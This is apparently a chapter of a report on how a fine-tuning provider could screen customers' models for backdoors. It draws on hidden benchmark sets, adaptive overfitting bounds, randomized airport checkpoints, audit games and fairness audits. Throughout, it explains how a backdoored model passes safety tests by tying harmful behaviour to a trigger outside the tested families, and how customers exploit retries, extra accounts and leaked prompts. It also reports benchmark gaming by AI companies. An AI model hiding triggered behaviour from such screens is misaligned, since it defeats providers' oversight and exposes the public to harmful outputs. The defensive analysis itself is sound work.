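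The biggest difference between Volkswagen's cars and a backdoored model is when the misbehavior has to happen. The cars had to pollute during ordinary driving, or the company would have gained nothing. If a car exceeds the limit on 80% of ordinary trips, three randomly chosen trips have a 99% chance of including at least one violation. Similarly, if a customer sells the public a chatbot that rarely refuses, a sample of ordinary requests will reveal the harmful answers, because they are what the customer is selling. A backdoored model can behave well in all ordinary use and still give the customer what it wants.

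The closest thing to a road test for a model fine-tuned by a hostile customer is to check the customer's own requests after deployment, because any trigger the customer uses must appear in them. Spot checks may still miss it, because the customer may want only a handful of harmful answers, whereas Volkswagen's advantage depended on millions of miles of ordinary driving. If 5 requests out of 100,000 are harmful and the provider reviews a random 1%, it has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

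## Hidden test sets and what repeated submissions reveal

Volkswagen's engineers could read the whole emissions test before they wrote software to beat it. Many people who test AI models try to prevent similar cheating by keeping their questions secret. Most experience with secret questions comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A secret benchmark can fail if someone gets hold of the questions, or if participants submit often enough to learn from their results even without seeing the questions.

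### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, is the benchmark most like a provider's screen. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks with companies and universities. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories of harm, from violent crime to medical advice without a disclaimer, and two sets of 12,000 English prompts each, split evenly among the categories. Developers use the practice set to find problems, and MLCommons uses the official set to grade models. A tenth of the practice set is public and developers can request the rest, but the official set is confidential.

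MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the prompts, and each wrote about a third. The prompts had to be new, and the contracts barred suppliers from licensing them to anyone else. About half the prompts imitate a user who directly asks for something harmful, and the rest imitate one who knows a little about AI safety and adds a misleading excuse. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool and kept others in reserve. It now also offers the safety test in French and Chinese, with more than 24,000 prompts per language.

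The random split gives MLCommons a way to detect cheating. A model that has seen neither set should do about equally well on both, so a much better practice score suggests that the developer trained on the practice prompts. If a model answers 5% of prompts harmfully, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 0.55 percentage points only about one time in 20. Within a single category, the gap would have to exceed 1.9 points. (The real thresholds are somewhat higher, because some prompts are variants of each other and don't count as independent evidence.)

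No public comparison shows whether scores differ between the two sets. Ghosh and colleagues don't give one, and MLCommons' *Technical Users* does not permit developers to publish practice results. A provider that screens customer models could make the comparison itself by publishing half of its prompts and hiding the rest. Honest customers could test their models on realistic examples, and a large gap between scores on the two halves would expose anyone who had trained on the published half. The organizers of a contest on AIcrowd, a machine learning competition platform, do something similar. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, they score every entry on 50 public and 50 private items, then retest up to two entries per team on newly generated ones.

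MLCommons also hides its grader, a group of AI models that judge the answers together. A developer who had the grader could use it as a filter in a product, which would then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. Microsoft, by contrast, sells its customers evaluators that may closely resemble the grader in its own screen.

The benchmark also has rules against gaming. Developers may not tune a model to refuse whole topics because the test covers them, and MLCommons can ban offenders permanently. MLCommons does not run official tests on demand. Ghosh and colleagues planned to add new prompts periodically and check whether models did worse on those than on the old ones. They were not searching the internet for leaked prompts when they listed their precautions.

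### Who holds the questions

Keeping a test secret requires control over everyone who has a copy. In late 2024, OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it receives only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the 300 problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent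 math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used them to develop o3. No evidence contradicts him, but outsiders had no independent way to check. Epoch AI was still finalizing the held-out set when it published its clarification. Even a finished set of 50 problems gives only a rough check, since a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

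Withholding the solutions to a mathematics test protects it, because a developer who has only the problems must still solve them. It would not protect a safety test, because the correct response to a harmful request is usually to refuse, so anyone who has the prompts effectively has the answers.

Most outside testing also reveals the prompts to the company whose model is being tested. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a tester has to send the full prompt with every request, and the company can log it. The company can also tell which requests belong to the test. MLCommons arranges special channels with companies in advance, because thousands of harmful requests would otherwise set off their abuse detection. These companies therefore know that a test is under way, whereas Volkswagen had to infer it from the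 steering wheel.

Google DeepMind tried a technical solution in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that outside testers had until then relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts. Google put its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, and the testers put their secret prompts into the same enclave. This kept the prompts hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from the testers. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), one test used private AILuminate prompts and another used prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in that country. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust the cryptography and the hardware. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation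 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, that used only public material.

Public agencies can also hold test data. NIST, the US standards agency, is starting a program that tests AI models on unseen data in an isolated environment, initially for image analysis.

A provider that screens its customers' models has an easier task than any of these testers because it holds both the model and the prompts. It can run the test on its own machines, so the customer never needs to see the prompts. The prompts can still leak through employees, contractors who write them, or poorly protected logs. If the provider tries to help customers by showing them which prompts their models failed, it can't rely on those prompts again.

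### Leaked and memorized questions

Once questions are on the internet, they can end up in training data without anyone intending to cheat. Truong and colleagues cite an early example: GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming contest problems and none of ten recent ones. MLCommons' *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) notes that even companies with policies against training on test data struggle to keep it out of their enormous datasets.

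Exposure to a test may sometimes lower a model's score. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports an experiment with a published scenario that gives a model the opportunity to commit insider trading. According to Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, the experimenters wrote 200 versions with the same meaning and ran each one 100 times on every model. Some newer models misbehaved on the published wording but not on the variants. The experimenters don't know the cause, and they could not establish whether the scenario had entered the training data despite its canary string, a unique marker that helps developers exclude a document from training. If leaked prompts can make a safe model look unsafe, they could lead a provider to reject an honest customer whose model inherited the problem from the provider's base model.

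MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, to show how quickly benchmarks lose value. Across 26 benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons expects it to degrade as well. MLCommons plans to retire prompts that no longer distinguish between models and replace them with others that keep the same balance of subjects and difficulty.

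### How a secret wears out through use

Participants can learn about a hidden test from their scores. Suppose contestants have 4,000 yes/no questions whose answers the organizer keeps secret. One contestant repeatedly submits random guesses, learns the exact score each time, and combines the guesses according to their scores. After 1,000 submissions, the combination would score about 65% on the hidden answers. It would still score 50% on new questions because it uses no knowledge of the subject.

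Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. Overfitting means matching the particular items in a dataset instead of the general pattern, and it is adaptive when each attempt depends on earlier results. Ordinary margins of error assume that the organizer tests a model chosen without reference to the hidden set, which is no longer true after many rounds of feedback. In the example, the false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden items.

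*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a remedy. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the analyst can examine freely and a hidden holdout set. For each question, it calculates the answer on both sets. If the answers are close, it returns the one from the training set, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

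To answer m questions with an error of at most τ, the holdout needs on the order of √B × log(m) / τ² items, leaving out smaller terms, where B is the number of times the analyst overfits the training set and needs correcting. These corrections use up the holdout, while the total number of questions matters little because it enters only through its logarithm. A provider with public practice prompts could apply the same idea by reporting only the practice score as long as a model's practice and hidden scores agree.

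*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses competitions such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and see their rank on a public leaderboard. Organizers already rounded scores and limited submissions, but had little theory for judging how much this helped. The Ladder algorithm displays a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it displays the old score. A team therefore can't learn from small differences, which are mostly noise. The algorithm held up against practical attacks and worked well on submissions from a real Kaggle competition.

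*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the mathematical argument depends on the length of the record of everything the leaderboard displayed. If the margin is η and scores lie between 0 and 1, the best score can rise at most 1/η times. For each rise, the record has to specify which of the k submissions caused it and what the new score was. This takes about log₂(k/η) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question, so the whole record is about (1/η) × log₂(k/η) bits long. The number of hidden items needed to keep the error below ε is proportional to that length divided by ε². If η is roughly equal to ε, that number is on the order of log(k/ε) / ε³.

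The number of test items needed therefore depends much more on the accuracy required than on the number of submissions. At an error of 5 percentage points, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the number of items needed by about 60%. Halving the error multiplies it by at least eight.

This result assumes that each team has one account. A team with several accounts gets a separate record for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden items must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts, M, to roughly M / ε³. Ten accounts require ten times as many items. A provider that cannot recognize a customer's other accounts therefore loses most of the Ladder's benefit.

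### Whether participants overfit in practice

Researchers have found surprisingly little adaptive overfitting on popular image benchmarks. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had reused for years, and followed the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, often by a larger margin. If years of reuse had produced false progress, the most recent models should have lost the most accuracy. The paper concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Roelofs et al. (2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

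These results show that a hidden test set can survive heavy use by people who are mostly trying to build better models, but they are less reassuring about people trying to beat the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, where commercial incentives were stronger. Users of the site enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to the summary in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Arena also showed users proprietary models more often than open ones, which gave the developers of proprietary models more data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that companies were overfitting to the Arena. It also acknowledges that the site began as an academic project and that its problems may have built up gradually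 through concessions to large companies.

Publishing only the best result makes a model look safer than it is, even if nobody learns anything between tests. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model, each on its own random sample of 330 prompts, and every version answers 10% of such prompts harmfully. By chance, the best of the ten will typically score about 7.5%. A hostile customer who submits ten versions and deploys whichever one passes benefits in the same way.

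Arena's users keep writing new prompts, so companies could not have got ahead just by memorizing a fixed list. But companies could still learn what these users tend to ask and which answers they prefer.

### How much a verdict reveals

The argument about the length of the record also applies to a provider's screen. A pass/fail verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. It carries less if the customer can predict the result. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of passing, the verdict carries 0.47 bits on average. A separate pass or fail for each of OpenAI's 13 categories carries at most 13 bits. Reporting the exact number of bad answers out of 330, without naming any category, would carry up to 8.4 bits.

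These figures limit how far a customer can overfit. The customer chooses the first model without feedback. After one pass/fail verdict, there are two possible second models, one for each result, and after two verdicts, four possible third models. A plan for ten jobs therefore includes at most 1,023 possible models. With pass/fail verdicts in 13 categories, each job multiplies the possibilities by 8,192 instead of 2.

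For any single model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance of a misleadingly good score. The chance that the harmful-answer rate on n random prompts is lower than the true rate by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). If the customer's plan includes N possible models, the chance that any of them gets such a score is at most

N × e^(−2nε²).

If the provider accepts a 5% chance that one or more of N models will score at least 10 percentage points too high, it needs (ln N + ln 20) / 0.02 hidden prompts.

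| Jobs | Pass/fail, customer stops after a pass | Pass/fail, customer continues | Verdict in 13 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 10 | 265 | 500 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 380 | 3,600 | 45,000 |

The requirement is low for a customer who stops after a pass, because every earlier verdict must have been a fail, which leaves only one possible model at each step. For a customer who continues after a pass, a fixed hidden set of 330 prompts meets the standard for up to five jobs with pass/fail verdicts, but only one with category verdicts.

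The table probably overstates the danger, because the bound covers any plan, even one that only someone who already knew the prompts could write. Kaggle contestants know the questions but not the answers, so they can change one answer and see how the score moves. A provider's customer doesn't know the questions and can change only the model's general behavior, for example by adding refusals in a category the model failed. Such a change isn't overfitting if it also makes the model safer on real requests.

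### Defenses and their cost to honest customers

Coarser verdicts reveal less but make it harder for honest customers to repair their models. Naming only the worst category would be a reasonable compromise. That verdict has 14 possible values, including a pass, and carries at most 3.8 bits. For ten jobs, the provider would need about 1,300 hidden prompts instead of 4,200, and most honest customers would still know where to start repairs. The provider could also add random noise to the score before comparing it with the pass mark, but some honest customers' models close to the mark would then fail for no reason anyone could explain to them.

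If the provider uses fresh prompts after each failure, whatever the customer learned about the old ones becomes useless. The supply of prompts limits how often the provider can do this. A reserve of 12,000, as large as AILuminate's official set, would last for 36 failures at 330 prompts each. Fresh prompts also give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. An unchanged model will get nearly the same score each time on a fixed set, but with new prompts every attempt is a new draw, and a bad model may eventually get an easy set. The provider can offset this by using more prompts after each failure. That takes more computing time and makes honest customers wait longer, but it also gives them a more accurate result.

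Limiting retries reduces both what a customer can learn about the hidden test and the chance of passing it by luck. A limit of three failures in a row would stop an honest customer whose model has a 5% chance of failing each test only about once in 8,000 cases. If the model is borderline and has a 50% chance of failing, the customer would reach the limit one time in eight. A borderline model may have a legitimate purpose, such as discussing violence or self-harm with professionals, so a provider could have a person review the case after the third failure instead of refusing further jobs.

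Retry limits only work if the provider links accounts that belong to the same customer. A customer with ten accounts and ten jobs on each gets 100 verdicts, which raises the number of prompts required in the table from 500 to 3,600 for pass/fail verdicts. Providers can compare payment details, training files and patterns of use, but they must then collect and keep more information about everyone. They will also make mistakes. A consultancy that fine-tunes models for 20 clients may look like one customer with 20 accounts, and one client's failure could count against the others.

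Economic theory offers some support for hiding and randomizing tests. Truong and colleagues review economic models in which a company decides how much effort to spend on a test. In one, the examiner announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results, and the company responds by working on everything that might count. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its questions private, in line with Kerckhoffs's argument about ciphers. But the economic models assume that doing well on more of the test takes more effort, which isn't true for a customer whose backdoored AI model still refuses ordinary harmful requests.

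Enlarging the hidden set from 330 prompts to 45,000 or putting it in a secure enclave does not help if the set does not contain the trigger. Ghosh and colleagues warn that AILuminate does not represent expert attackers, who could get harmful answers substantially more often by adapting their requests to a particular model. A hostile customer has a further advantage because it chose the data used to fine-tune the model.

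## Random checks at airports and in audits of online platforms

A provider that cannot test for everything can choose at random what to test for. The police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) adopted this approach in 2007 because they had too few officers to watch every road and terminal at once.

### How ARMOR scheduled checkpoints

Before 2007, the airport police ran each vehicle checkpoint every other day. Anyone who watched the roads for a week could work out when to drive in to avoid them. Officers could not solve this by improvising, because people tend to fall into patterns when they try to act randomly.

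*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the program that took over the scheduling. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. It calculates a probability for every possible arrangement and then draws one according to those probabilities. Suppose there are two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B lead to much more valuable targets than road C. ARMOR might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and road C 30%.

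Game theorists call a set of probabilities like this a mixed strategy, and the situation at the airport a Stackelberg game. In such a game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it before choosing. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower can learn the odds but not the result of the draw. An intruder who watches LAX for months may discover that road C has a checkpoint 30% of the time, but still won't know whether it will have one tomorrow. The odds can be public, like the design of Kerckhoffs's cipher, as long as the draw stays secret, like the key.

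Committing first can be an advantage. Pita and colleagues give an example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play top, which gives it more whatever the follower does. The follower then plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader first commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to a coin toss between top and bottom, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so it plays right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader could get almost 3.67 by raising the probability of top to just under two-thirds. Above two-thirds, the follower would switch to left.

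The games at LAX were much larger. In the largest, for the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible deployments, and an attacker could choose one of seven terminals or stay away. The payoffs depended on the damage an attack would do, the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker in that day's traffic, and the type of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed groups. The police didn't know which type they would face, so ARMOR assigned each a probability.

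Choosing the right odds mattered more than having more dogs. For one Friday, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37, while six units sent to terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. These scores are calculated from the game's payoffs, which researchers and airport experts estimated, so they are only as reliable as those estimates. However, the best odds hardly changed as the share of one attacker type rose from 10% to 90%.

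The evidence from the airport is weaker. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later account by ARMOR's developers, reports that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly after ARMOR began, but acknowledges that attacks are too rare to provide a good test. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a similar system since 2009, and the Coast Guard has used another for patrols in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. This suggests that security officials found the method practical, but not that it prevented attacks.

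Attackers may not always know how likely a defender is to check a given target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) argues that a game in which both sides move at once is sometimes a better model. A hostile customer submitting a first job may know little about the screen, but a provider should still assume that the odds of a check will leak.

### Ten families of test prompts

Suppose a provider has ten families of test prompts, each covering one kind of situation, such as a language, a profession or a type of document. Every family needs its own graders and expert reviewers, so the provider can run only three per job. A hostile customer's model misbehaves in one family, and a test in that family always finds the behavior.

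If the provider always tests the same three of the ten families and the customer knows which, the customer uses one of the other seven and always passes. If the provider secretly draws three families at random for each job, it catches 30% of attempts, even if the customer knows the method, because every family is equally likely to be tested. The provider cannot improve on 30% by changing the odds, because testing one family more often means testing another less often, and the customer would choose the one tested less.

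If customers can retry freely, a 30% detection rate does little to stop hostile ones. A hostile customer passes 70% of the time and needs an average of 1/0.7 = 1.43 attempts. Even if the provider refuses further jobs after three failures, 97.3% of hostile customers will get a model through before then. The provider would do better to test all ten families on every job that follows a failure. A hostile customer would then have one 70% chance per account, and if 1% of honest jobs fail, the extra testing would affect only about one honest job in a hundred.

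If a successful attack earns the customer G and getting caught carries a penalty of L, an attempt is worth 0.7G − 0.3L on average. It stops being profitable once L is more than 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 times G. A customer who expects to make $10,000 from a forbidden model would lose money on average only if the penalty were more than $23,333.

| Families tested per job | Attempts caught | Average attempts needed if retries are free | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
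|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.11 | 9 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.43 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 | 0.25 |

Equal odds are best only if all families are equally valuable to the customer. Suppose harmful answers in one family are worth 10 and those in each of the others are worth 1, with no penalty for getting caught. Under equal odds, the customer chooses the valuable family and expects to gain 7. The provider can instead test that family in 92% of jobs and each of the others in 23%, which still averages three families per job. The customer's expected gain is then about 0.77 whichever family it chooses.

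### The price of punishment

In a standard security game, the defender chooses only where to inspect. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, let the defender choose a punishment as well. Their example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. If the hospital audits a given access with probability p, an employee who commits a violation there can expect

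p(Uₐ − x) + (1 − p)Uᵤ,

where Uₐ is the value of the violation to the employee if the hospital audits it, Uᵤ is its value otherwise, and x is the punishment. Setting Uₐ to 0, Uᵤ to G, x to L and p to 0.3 gives the 0.7G − 0.3L of the ten-family example.

Severity also lowers the hospital's payoff by a times x, whether or not the hospital catches anyone, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace. So the harshest punishment is not always the best. The model assumes that employees know the audit probabilities, which Blocki and colleagues consider a strength, for much the same reason as Kerckhoffs.

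When a provider sets severe penalties, the cost falls mainly on honest customers whose models fail by mistake. If the false positive rate is 1%, a penalty of $23,333 costs an honest customer $233 per job on average. That is high, but a customer whose model is worth $1,000 would still make a profit. To deter someone who expects to make $1 million, the penalty must exceed $2.33 million. The honest customer would then lose more than $23,000 per job on average and would go elsewhere. So a provider can use penalties against small-scale abuse, but needs a higher detection rate for attacks with large payoffs. Penalties, like bans, also do little against attackers who use disposable accounts.

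*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to allow several inspections at once and a separate punishment for each target. A provider could similarly ban customers for failures in its most dangerous categories and charge for a retry in the others. It could also have a person review each case before imposing the heavier penalty, which would lower the false positive rate where mistakes do the most harm.

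*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) points out that in security games, the cost of inspection does not grow with the number of attackers. An airport checkpoint covers every car on its road, but a provider has to screen each model separately, so its costs grow with the number of models.

### Testing again after deployment

The provider can keep testing a model after deployment. If the provider draws three new families every month, its chance of having caught the hostile customer rises from 30% after one round to 51% after two, 76% after four, and 1 − 0.7¹² = 98.6% after twelve. Repeating the original three families every month would leave the chance at 30%.

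Because the customer cannot change a model already in service, shuffling the ten families once for each model and testing three per month in that order is more efficient than drawing independently each month. The provider's chance of having found the behavior is then 30% after the first month, 60% after the second, 90% after the third and 100% after the fourth. The order has to stay secret, or the customer would choose the last family on the list. If tests in the right family sometimes miss the behavior, the provider should reshuffle and start again when it reaches the end.

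Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1% per round, independent monthly tests would flag about 11% of safe models within a year. The provider should therefore confirm a failure with a second test before shutting down a model that someone's business depends on.

How much re-testing deters a hostile customer depends on how long the customer needs the model. With independent draws, the provider takes 3.3 rounds on average to find the behavior. Being caught that soon would ruin a customer who sells continuing access to a forbidden chatbot. But a customer who wanted only a few answers will have gotten them on the first evening, and will keep them even if the provider later bans the customer.

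### A trigger in an eleventh family

If the customer ties the behavior to an eleventh family that the provider has never considered, neither the first draw nor twelve months of new draws can catch it.

In general, let qᵢ be the probability that the provider uses test distribution i, and hᵢ the chance that a test from that distribution contains the trigger. The chance that the trigger comes up is the average over the possible distributions:

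q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₖhₖ.

In the ten-family example, there are 120 ways to choose three families, each with probability 1/120. Any given family is in 36 of them, so the average is 36/120, or 30%. For the eleventh family, every hᵢ is zero, so the average is zero whatever the odds. Randomization gives the provider only a share of the detection ability its tests already have together, so the provider needs a new test to catch the eleventh family.

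A provider can use the same formula to decide when to draw families at random and when to spread its prompts over all of them. Suppose the provider has enough graders and reviewers but can run only 330 prompts per job. It can put 33 in each of the ten families or 110 in each of three families drawn at random. Suppose also that 2% of the prompts in one family contain the trigger, and that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears.

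| Bad answers needed to fail the model | 33 prompts in all ten families | 110 prompts in three random families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 27% |
| 3 in the same family | 3% | 11% |

Spreading the prompts across families works better if a single bad answer is enough to fail a model. Some providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, tolerate a few bad answers to protect honest customers. A thin spread then rarely produces enough bad answers in one family to fail the model, so concentrating the prompts on random families works better. Both detection rates are low, so a provider with a lenient pass mark might prefer to have a person read any surprising answer, even from a model that passes.

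### Companies that adjust their models to the auditor

Regulators face a related problem when they audit a company's AI model through questions and answers alone. Much of the research concerns fairness, often measured by the demographic parity gap. If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the gap is 15 percentage points. A company can cheat by changing its model after the audit, or by recognizing the auditor's questions and answering them differently.

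*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies companies that change their models after an audit. It assumes that the auditor knows the general type of model, and that the company must stand by its earlier answers because the auditor could repeat the questions. An estimate is manipulation-proof if it remains accurate for every model of that type that gives the same answers.

An ordinary random sample can fail this standard. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants in one group and rejects everyone in the other. An auditor asks for the decisions on 100 of the 200, chosen at random, and estimates the gap in approval rates to within about 10 percentage points. After the audit, the lender can change its decisions on the remaining 100 applicants and move the gap by up to 50 points without contradicting any of its answers.

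Random sampling still helps even if the company cannot switch models. In another of Yan and Zhang's examples, a small random sample estimates the gap to within 25 points with 90% probability, however large the population. An auditor who chooses questions by a fixed rule may have to ask about more than half the population, because two models with very different gaps can give the same answers to every question the rule selects. Similarly, a customer who knows which three families a provider tests can fine-tune a model to behave safely on those three and unsafely on others.

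To guard against later changes, Yan and Zhang designed an algorithm that chooses each question based on earlier answers. They tested it on simple linear models trained on two datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about students. When allowed 20 to 120 questions, it always left the company less room to change the gap than random sampling did.

This advantage disappears if the model is flexible enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company whose model could produce any pattern of answers at all. The answer to one question then gives no information about any other. They prove that the difference between the highest and lowest gaps still possible after the audit is

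2 − (share of the first group questioned + share of the second group questioned).

The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a difference of 2 means the auditor has ruled out nothing. Asking about 10% of each group reduces the difference only to 1.8, and asking about half reduces it to 1. The formula depends on how many people in each group the auditor asks about, not which ones, so no strategy can do better than a random sample with the same proportions. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can match any answers on a limited set of questions and remain accurate elsewhere, as many large models can.

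In their experiments, more flexible models did leave more room for manipulation on all three datasets. They tried 500 settings of four types of model and questioned a random 10% of each dataset, the largest of which had 22,268 people. For the most flexible models, the room for manipulation came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the datasets, while linear models left very little room on the larger datasets. These were small models that gave yes/no answers. Large language models are far more flexible, so a provider should not expect well-chosen questions alone to rule out a backdoor.

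### Knowledge the auditor keeps private

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, examine companies that recognize the auditor's questions, a realistic concern because regulators generally have to announce audits in advance. The auditor in their study has examples with known correct answers, such as posts that a moderation system ought to allow. A company that alters its answers to look fair will get more of these examples wrong, so the auditor can flag it if it makes more errors than a model with unaltered answers would.

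This works only if the examples are private. A company that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate. This is because an audit makes sense only if the auditor believes that at least one fair and plausible model exists, and the company can answer as that model would.

If the examples are private, the company's best option is to change as few answers as possible. Existing methods for making models fairer already calculate such changes, so a dishonest company can apply them to the audit questions alone. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested four of these methods on US census records and photographs of celebrities. The company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was nearly all the unfairness of the original models.

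Asking more questions helped in only one of the four plotted cases, a model that judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling. As the budget rose from 100 to 5,000 questions, the gap that a company could hide in this model fell to zero. The task is easy, so honest models make few errors and extra ones stand out. In the other three cases, honest models made enough errors that a company could hide some manipulation among them at any budget. Two papers from August 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) and *Fairness Auditing* (2026), still study auditors who can only ask questions.

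### How a fine-tuning provider's position differs

A provider controls the model it tests, so it can make sure that the weights it deploys are the ones it screened, which prevents a switch after the test. The customer also cannot answer the test prompts in the model's place. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need more than question-and-answer access, and a provider already has that additional access.

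A backdoor gets around the first two of these advantages because it puts safe and harmful behavior into one set of weights. After the screen, the customer can use the trigger to bring out the harmful behavior instead of swapping in a different model. A backdoored model and a safe one can give the same answers to every prompt in the screen, just as the lender's old and new models agree on every applicant the auditor asked about.

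Private knowledge of the correct answers is also less useful to a provider than to a platform auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot detect manipulation if its own examples are already perfectly fair, because the altered answers then look as plausible as honest ones. A safety screen has a similar problem, because the provider both expects a refusal and counts it as a pass, and a backdoored model refuses too.

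Fairness auditors also have an easier task. A lender that discriminates has to do so in its ordinary business, just as Volkswagen's cars had to pollute in ordinary driving, so a few hundred random questions will reveal a large gap between groups if the lender answers honestly. A backdoored model can behave normally except when a prompt contains its trigger, which random questions are unlikely to include.

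The provider's most useful private information is probably the training data, which most outside auditors never see. If a customer's files contain a kind of document that none of the ten families covers, the provider can add an eleventh family for that job. This raises hᵢ above zero for a trigger that the standard tests would always miss, as long as the data contains some hint of it.

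## New test prompts written for each model

A provider can have an AI model write new test prompts for each fine-tuning job. If the model writes them from a general description of the harm, every customer gets the same kind of test in different words. Writing them from the customer's own training files tailors the test to that customer, and the prompts may then include a trigger that no general test would contain.

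### Scenarios written from a description

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for exploring how a model behaves in many situations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation and the behavior to look for. In one published example, an AI adviser at a wealth management firm finds a file showing that it will soon be told to favor risky investments for every client. Another model, the auditor, acts out everything around the model under test. The auditor can set the tested model's standing instructions, send it messages, invent software tools for it, make up those tools' results, write the opening of its reply, go back to an earlier point in the conversation, or end it. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

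Petri came with 111 seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more.

A companion tool measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe its four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behavior and works out how it might show itself.
2. It invents scenarios, each with a user, a setting and standing instructions for the model under test.
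3. A model acts out each scenario with the model under test.
4. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

Anthropic built these tools to study its own and other companies' models, not to screen customers' fine-tuned ones. But a provider could give Bloom a description of each forbidden category and get hundreds of new prompts for each job.

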